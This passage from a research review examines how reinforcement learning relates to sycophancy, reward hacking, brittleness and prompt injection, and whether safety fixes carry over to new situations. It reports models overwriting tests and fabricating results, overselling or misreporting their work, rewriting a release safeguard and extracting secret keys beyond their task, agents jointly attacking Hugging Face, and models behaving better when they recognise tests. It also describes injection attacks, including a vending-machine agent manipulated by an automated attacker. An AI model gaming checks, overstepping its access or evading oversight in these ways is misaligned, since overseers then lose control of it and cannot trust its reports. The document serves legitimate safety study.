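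None of this refutes the prediction that RL would make models give way less often if an answer key set the score and the training conversations included users who push back. RLVR on ordinary maths and code problems gives a model little reason to learn to hold its position. One direct attempt produced no lasting improvement. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-4B was sycophantic on 31% of 100 validation questions early in training, 23% a little later and 32% after two passes through the data. With so few questions, even the temporary dip could be chance.

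## Reward hacking: whether more reinforcement learning means more of it

RL increases hallucination or sycophancy only when they happen to raise the reward, whereas a successful reward hack raises it by definition.

Even so, an RL run does not necessarily increase hacking, because a hack becomes more common only if the model sometimes tries it and it scores better on average than the model's other attempts. Experiments have produced different results on how readily RL leads to hacking, partly because they differ in these two conditions.

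### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks, such as cleaning a dataset, training a small model on it and reporting the results. Every task had an honest solution, but a model could also cheat, for instance by copying answers from a file it had no reason to open. The instructions mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring, and a program searched the logs for signs of cheating.

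DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Each model had about 275 scored runs, so R1-Zero cheated roughly 38 times and V3 twice, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable. Each type had fewer than 100 runs, so a single case would be more than 1%, yet some of the listed rates are as low as 0.4%.

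The comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with SFT, which R1-Zero skipped, so R1-Zero's lack of good examples to imitate could explain part of the gap. Comparing V3 with a copy that also received R1-Zero's RL would better isolate the effect.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table shows how often seven of the models cheated:

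| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are small enough to be due to chance. Thaman points out that at each company, the models that rely most on RL for their reasoning cheat more than the others. But the amount of RL can't be the only factor, because the Claude 4.5 models were also trained with RL and never cheated on the standard tasks.

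Of the cheating runs by models that show their reasoning, 72% contained an explicit justification. R1-Zero, for example, made up performance figures for a model it had not trained and described this as producing a valid submission in the time available.

### Hacking that failed, receded and returned

Thaman tested finished models, so the benchmark doesn't show how reward hacking develops. Wu and Tang (2026) tracked it during training in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, although the prompt never suggested it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3.

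The models replaced the tests in many rollouts from the first step, but most of these hacks failed because the models' own code could not pass the new tests they wrote. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to replacing the tests, now with tests that always passed, and hacking dominated the rest of the run. Both models followed this pattern with each of five random seeds. A developer who had stopped at step 20 might have concluded that RL had eliminated the hacking.

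Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned so little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because Wu and Tang directly changed how much reward the models got from honest solutions.

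Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also trained models on flawed rewards. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which moved around small grids presented as text. In a grid called Boat Race, the model earned points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measured progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduced the reward only when a supervisor was present, but it always reduced the hidden score.

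Before RL, the models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score. After RL, the two largest earned a reward of about 22 points in Boat Race by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile, while their hidden scores ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. In Absent Supervisor, the reward exceeded the hidden score by about 15 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and in two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and rewarding randomness all failed to fix the problem. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and so never tried the intended one. RL worked well on another grid, where the reward matched the goal.

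Two details make these results less discouraging. The 14-billion-parameter model also got better at the intended task in Absent Supervisor, where its hidden score rose to about 25. The prompts also never stated the goal, so the models had only the reward to go on. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, which they had not trained on the grids, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

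### Models that barely learned to hack

The research group EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking to study. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and hints in each problem that could lead a model to the loophole. The team trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the training in many ways. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

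The team then used SFT to teach models 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen could find the hacks about as well as GPT-OSS but rarely looked for them unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that this is also why the Qwen models learned so slowly under RL.

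This fits the results of Wu and Tang, whose models tried to hack from the first step, so RL had hacking to reinforce. It also supports the pre-training view that what a model does before RL limits what RL can amplify. However, the EleutherAI runs were small, and a hack too rare to spread in them could still spread in a company's much larger run.

### From hacking to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, examined what else a model learns when it learns to hack. They gave a pre-trained Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated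 with people who had harmful aims, and it pretended to share its developers' goals while privately reasoning about other goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

The experiment shows that a flawed test can cause damage well beyond the tasks that use it. It doesn't show how often models discover such hacks unaided, because the researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks.

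The team tried several remedies. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety training helped more, as did preventing the hacks. The team also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable. The model still hacked almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%, likely because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as breaking rules.

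This remedy stops the spread of misconduct but not the hacking itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can also hide the misconduct, which then appears only when some feature of the situation triggers it.

### Work that only looks finished

The tasks described so far had automatic checks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reported in April 2026 that on work that is harder to check, models oversold what they had done, played down problems and sometimes claimed to have finished when they had skipped the hard parts. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult projects with little supervision.

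In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It reported that it had kept the old code deliberately, to make the program compatible with older versions. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

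AI reviewers caught only some of this cheating. They did better when told exactly what kind to look for, but a confident write-up could persuade them that failed work had succeeded. In another project, several copies of a model tried to improve the same number, and one got a much better result by blatantly cheating. The model that Greenblatt asked to merge their work did not mention the cheating, but identified it immediately when asked. Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks.

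Greenblatt thinks the main cause is RL on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks complete. The models tended to skip the parts where failure would be least visible, which fits both this explanation and Byrnes's prediction that models will mislead AI judges. But these are one expert's observations of finished models on tasks chosen for their difficulty, with no model trained without this RL for comparison. Some of the failures may also come from a lack of ability.

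Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone, on tasks equally close to the limits of the models of the day. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

### Training that never rewards stopping

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* proposes that models keep hacking because many training environments give no reward for admitting to being stuck, a cause that does not depend on any particular loophole. A person who had run out of honest ways to solve a programming task would tell whoever set it. In these environments, a model has nobody to tell, and a trick with a 1% chance of passing the tests has a higher expected reward than giving up. Over many such tasks, the model learns never to give up.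 The same incentive makes a model guess at a person's birthday when "I don't know" scores zero.

Impossible tasks make reward hacking worse, and they are common even in carefully built collections. The essay cites Epoch AI's finding that about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, contained an error. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that weren't in the instructions. A model trained on such tasks could often earn the reward only by cheating.

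Developers can add tasks that reward the model for reporting a problem, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But a missing file can be found within seconds. If training includes no tasks that prove impossible only after hours of work, the model may learn to report problems it finds early in a task but not those it finds late. Companies also buy training environments from many suppliers, who may disagree about when a model should ask for help. If they do, persisting is the only habit that most of the environments reward.

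The essay calls these ideas speculative and offers no direct evidence about companies' training environments. Greenblatt's observations also complicate the argument, because the Claude models often stopped too early. The two accounts are compatible if training rewards the appearance of success, since a model would then gain nothing by admitting failure. On a task with a strict automatic check, it would have to keep going until something passes, while on a task with a lenient judge it could stop and claim to have finished.

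Rewarding a model for stopping and reporting that it can't complete a task has the same risk as rewarding "I don't know". If the reward is too high, the model gives up on tasks it could have solved. Developers can avoid this by rewarding such reports only on tasks they know to be impossible. Even then, a hack that reliably passes the check gets as much reward as an honest report.

### The Hugging Face incident

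In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, a model must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models.

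Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack mainly to cheat by looking up solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags. They were looking for data on Hugging Face that would help them fool this check.

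OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. They acted on a belief about the reward, as OpenAI's o3 did when invented documents changed its beliefs about the grader. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

The evidence connecting this behaviour to training comes from OpenAI's search of earlier training records after the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original through a flaw in the setup, submitted a copy and received the reward. Such cheating increased over the training runs behind the internal model, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Some agents also learned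 to leave messages for one another during training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began with training in which agents were supposed to work together.

This record fits the view that RL amplifies any behaviour the scorer wrongly rewards, and the rewarded examples show how that can happen. It is not a controlled comparison, however, because OpenAI did not report results for a sibling model trained without the flawed tasks. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

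The test conditions also mattered. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Those instructions and software reduce the behavior without changing the trained model.

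OpenAI now plans to use more graders that assess how a model completed a task, and to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The argument about stopping implies a similar remedy.

### What better checks achieve

Thaman measured what happens when an evaluator closes the obvious loopholes, for example by restricting which files a model can read and protecting the code that scores it. Averaged over all the models, cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Evaluators can therefore prevent much of the hacking seen today with little effect on task completion. But the models were the same in both conditions, so the drop reflects fewer opportunities to cheat and isn't evidence that the models became less inclined to do so.

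Better checks during training should also weaken the inclination to hack, because failed hacks earn no reward, but they may not remove it entirely. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment called "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels". Researchers collected a model's solutions to programming problems under instructions that permitted cheating on faulty tests. They removed every solution that cheated and fine-tuned a model on the rest, without those instructions. The model still hacked far more often than before fine-tuning, apparently because the honest solutions came with reasoning that leaned towards cheating. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but RL also reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including reasoning in which the model considers a hack and decides against it.

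Wu and Tang tried to penalise models' tendency to take shortcuts. They identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguishes shortcuts from genuine solutions, and lowered the reward of rollouts in which the pattern was strong. This suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the pattern while the model wrote its answers. The method worked on a single known hack in small models, so it is still far from a general remedy.

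Better checks remove the hacks they cover, but the remaining hacks are concentrated on harder tasks. Cheating rates rose on Thaman's harder tasks even though the loopholes had not changed, and the Hugging Face agents came largely from tasks no model had solved. This doesn't prove that closing loopholes on easy tasks pushes hacking onto hard ones, since the hard tasks may have had more of it all along. Either way, developers face a similar problem, because as models improve, companies train them on harder tasks, where honest success is rarer and reliable checks are more difficult to build. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has found, but that some still get through as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

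## Brittleness: rewording, repetition and hostile input

A model that can solve a problem may still fail when someone repeats the question, rewords it or gives the model misleading instructions. RL may affect these three weaknesses differently. Training samples each question many times, so the reward depends on how often the model fails. Training includes rewordings and misleading instructions only if developers add them to the prompts.

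### The same question, asked again

A small error rate matters when a job needs many correct answers in a row. If a model is right 99% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 90%.

Most benchmarks average over single attempts or count the best of several, so they reveal little about this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure it with 544 easy questions. Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

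The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The writers kept an original only if at least one of five existing models failed it in four tries and at least three of four people solved it unaided. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, although 16 of the 18 models in the main results were released after the writers finished collecting questions.

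Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates the chance that four attempts at each of the four versions, 16 in all, would all be right. If a model got a version right six times out of six, four attempts drawn from those six are certain to be right. With five right the chance is 1/3, with four it is 1/15, and with fewer it is zero. Multiplying the four chances gives the family's score, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 1/3 for that family. The table gives averages for seven of the models:

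| Model | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

Even with these scores, the best models are no worse than people, who were right 90.8% of the time on the originals. But people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which the models often got wrong.

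Kelly and colleagues take the last column as evidence that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks. That is generous, because a model gets full credit there for solving one version of a question once. GPT-6.2 Astra's other scores suggest that it can't solve some versions. If its errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would give it 16 correct attempts out of 16 in only about 70% of families. It managed this in 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on roughly 11 questions that it almost never gets right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

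Longer reasoning mainly helps with the second group. When GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned only briefly, its score for 16 right answers fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, but the share of questions it could solve within four attempts stayed at 97.9%. The benefit also depends on the task. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on maths and symbol puzzles from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Two other Google models gained nothing overall.

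This is indirect evidence about RL. OpenAI uses RL to teach its models to reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the comparison changes only how long a finished model reasons, not how it was trained.

Yue and colleagues found that RL raises a model's success on a single attempt but narrows the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. If the same happens on easy questions, RL should make a model's answers more consistent, including some wrong ones. That would fit Tülu 3's results, in which confident right answers and confident errors both increased during RLVR.

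For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in "a handful of cases" the chatbots clearly failed to stay consistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A company can update a chatbot or its search tool within ten weeks, so these changes are weaker evidence of an erratic model than differences among six attempts at the same question under fixed conditions.

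### Reworded and altered questions

The 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' results seldom failed all four versions of a question, although a model that lacked the necessary skill should fail them all. In 61–85% of the families (an original question and its three variants) where one of these models made any mistake, it had trouble with only one version and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. The original was no more likely than a variant to be the difficult version.

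Different models also tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined. The models come from three companies with their own training methods, so a quirk in one company's reward is unlikely to explain the pattern. The models may share a weakness from similar pre-training data or similar ways of processing images, or the variant may be harder. Reviewers checked that the variants kept the same logic, but the four people who tried each question saw only the originals, so nobody knows whether people would have failed the variant too.

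Some mistakes point more directly to pre-training. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked what had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the writers had changed. Pre-training text contains the well-known riddle many times and the altered one rarely or never. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the mistakes by cause, and a second judge chose the same one 84% of the time. The first judge classed 73% of wrong answers as errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, so the exam is better evidence about vision than about wording.

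All of this evidence is correlational. The exam compares only finished models, so it cannot show whether RL made any of them more or less sensitive to rewording. Kelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that agents' consistency and robustness to small changes had improved more slowly than their accuracy, but this result has the same limitation.

A direct test would give original and altered questions to the checkpoints immediately before and after RL. Even then, the result could depend on how brittleness is measured. Suppose RL raises a model's score from 60% to 80% on the original questions and from 45% to 60% on the altered ones. The model now answers more of the altered questions correctly, but the gap has grown from 15 to 20 points, which looks like greater brittleness. As a share of the original score, however, the drop is a quarter both before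 and after RL.

### Hostile input

An attacker chooses the change to the input that does the most damage. In a prompt injection, the attacker gives a model instructions that conflict with those it should follow. The attacker may be the user, or, in an indirect injection, may put the instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. An automated attacker got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

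That attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model. OpenAI rewarded it for finding prompts that made other models break higher-priority instructions, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. OpenAI expanded this adversarial training for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. On OpenAI's test of indirect injections, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which cut the rate of successful attacks by a factor of about 18.

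A determined attacker won't stop after one try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would give the following chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | 3.77% per attempt | 0.21% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% |

Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, which lowers the chance of success against a typical task, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it. A large competition gives some idea of how often human attackers succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. About 8,600 of their 272,000 attempts succeeded, including some against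 every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For each model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But they had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could read the whole conversation before planting their text.

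More capable models were only slightly more robust in the competition. This suggests that training a model to be more capable, with RL or otherwise, does little to protect it from attack. The conclusion is tentative because the competition included only 13 models, most of which ran without written reasoning.

Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra. New attacks aimed at Astra might succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past it, although it had stopped every attack in earlier tests.

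### Attackers that the model has not met

Attack success fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test and about 3.5-fold per attempt on Gray Swan's. The tests differ in many ways, but one difference that would produce such a gap is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach for both training and testing. A model can learn to recognise one attacker's habits without becoming much harder to fool in general.

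To check for this, researchers use a held-out attacker, one whose attacks never went into the training data. OpenAI did this in its jailbreak tests. In one test, half of a fixed set of prompts came from a held-out attacker, and Astra had a high rate of refusing to give unsafe help. Its lead over earlier models on that set is less informative, because the attackers were told to defeat earlier models.

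OpenAI's tests with longer conversations are harder to pass. They use held-out attackers, quite different from those in training, that read the model's replies and change their approach. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help on any attempt, a standard much like that of Humanity's First Exam. Astra also did better than its predecessors on these tests. OpenAI calls this "promising evidence of robustness generalization", and it is the best sign in these results that the model learned more than how to handle its training attackers.

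It is less clear how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models, and OpenAI changed the pre-training data between them. Gray Swan tested what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, so other protections may have contributed to the 8.5%. Adversarial training can use SFT as well as RL, so part of the gain may not come from RL.

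Results for smaller models are more mixed. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect injections on OpenAI's test. Both had adversarial training based on GPT-Red. Sol was somewhat more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Luna was less robust than GPT-5.6 Luna, which had an attack success rate of 2.94% (97.06% resisted) according to TechRepublic. OpenAI may have changed the test between releases, so the apparent decline could be an artefact. Still, these results don't justify assuming that Astra's 99.79% extends to the cheaper models that far more people use.

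Making a model resistant to attack can also make it worse at ordinary work. A model that ignored everything in its emails would be safe from injections but useless as an assistant. 鲍 reports that OpenAI noticed its newer models sometimes mistaking an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. Protections outside the model can also interfere with ordinary work. On Humanity's First Exam, safety refusals blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to harmless questions. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score for 16 right answers from 63.0% to 67.4%.

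### Why training against an attacker helps

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so ordinary RL gets less training signal as a model becomes more reliable. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight attempts are all correct. At 99% accuracy the share is 92%, and at 99.9% it is 99%. The failures left on Humanity's First Exam are largely occasional slips and questions the model never gets right, so more RL on similar questions should remove them slowly, if at all.

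An automated attacker avoids this problem by searching for inputs that defeat the current model. Failures that are rare in use then become common in training, where RL can reduce them. This probably explains much of why hostile input shows the clearest improvement of the three. It also fits Schulman's view that RL should make models less brittle to whatever variation developers include in training. The held-out tests suggest that the gain extends somewhat beyond that variation, but an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts is still high for an agent that can spend its user's money.

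Developers could treat rewording in the same way, by having one model search for versions of easy questions that another gets wrong and then training on them. The exam is the product of a similar search done by hand. This approach looks promising for text and symbols, since models can usually solve some version of the question and longer reasoning removes many of the errors. It looks less promising for visual questions, because a model that never detects the hidden key on a crowded ring has no correct rollout to reinforce, and extra reasoning about the picture has so far helped little.

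## Whether a repair carries over to situations outside training

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to ask before it deletes files, and the agent then always asks when tested on file deletion. Its perfect score would be the same whether it had learned to be careful with anything it cannot undo, to ask only about files, or to ask only when somebody seems to be checking. If it learned to ask only about files, it might still shut down a rented server without asking, because no training task involved servers.

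To find out what the agent learned, testers need situations that differ from its training and don't look like tests. Meeting both conditions is hard because a situation invented to be unlike the training tasks often looks artificial.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains an unusually large set of such tests. Astra made fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and resisted hostile input better. It also did much better on tests of whether a model respects limits and reports its work honestly. The comparison covers everything OpenAI changed between the two models, not just RL.

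The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to build a test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym. OpenAI planted an easier target, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding computer systems. In one version, the honeypot was an internal server for software packages, outside the agent's task, with a flaw that let an agent make itself an administrator and steal the flag. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the problems honestly and so nearly always ended with nothing to submit.

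OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that those penalties carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity. The table gives the failure rates from this test and several others:

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot during a hard ExploitGym problem | 55.4% | 0% |
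| Tries to get round a reviewing model that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Obeys improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causes harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Causes harm in simulated office work, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra cannot have practised on the tests with the reviewing model and the warnings, because OpenAI built them after Astra had finished training. The office tests are closer to its training, which taught it to follow rules about when to ask for approval. Even so, Astra caused less harm without the written rules than GPT-5.6 Sol did with them.

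Astra also misreported its work less often. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models were given tasks that needed a search tool, but the tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this about ten times as often as Astra. In an updated version of the test, the rates were 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty. Astra did better each time, but the size of the ratio deserves little weight because it changed fivefold between versions of one simple test.

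### Replaying real work

Tests designed to elicit misbehavior overstate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To estimate the change in ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one, while another language model simulated the software tools' replies. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehavior in each result.

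GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the counts are small enough that the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. Milder flags fell by a smaller proportion, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

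The remaining serious cases resemble the old ones. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, and Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception for itself.

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI trained with the same types of data and methods, improved less. It had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar set of tasks, and it carried out the improper instructions on the message board in 11% of samples.

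### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, with no real system within reach. In the simulations, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. For example, it wrote malicious code and offered it to an open-source project, or invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

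When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. This suggests that Astra follows limits it is told about much better than limits it has to infer. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI runs on Astra, showed a similar pattern in tests. They passed all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions halfway through a task. When they had to infer the limits of a new task from records and context, they overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples after five intervening tasks and in 19.7% after ten. Explicit barriers do not always stop Astra, however, and it tried to get round warnings in 19% of rollouts.

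It is more troubling that Astra attacked simulated open-source projects after never attacking the planted server in the honeypot test. In both tests, the model faced a cybersecurity problem it could hardly solve and had an illegitimate way forward that no instruction expressly prohibited. Whatever it learned about targets outside its task did not reliably extend from one kind of target to the other.

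The institute was cautious about its result because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its surroundings are simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it, so a model's statement that a target is fake doesn't guarantee that it would spare a real one.

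### Evaluation awareness

The same problem affects the good results. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, and it may behave better than it would in use. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate m when it thinks the situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the tests. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) · m

A model that recognises half of its tests therefore looks twice as well behaved as it is.

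Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra over three days. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised the tests so often and there was so little time.

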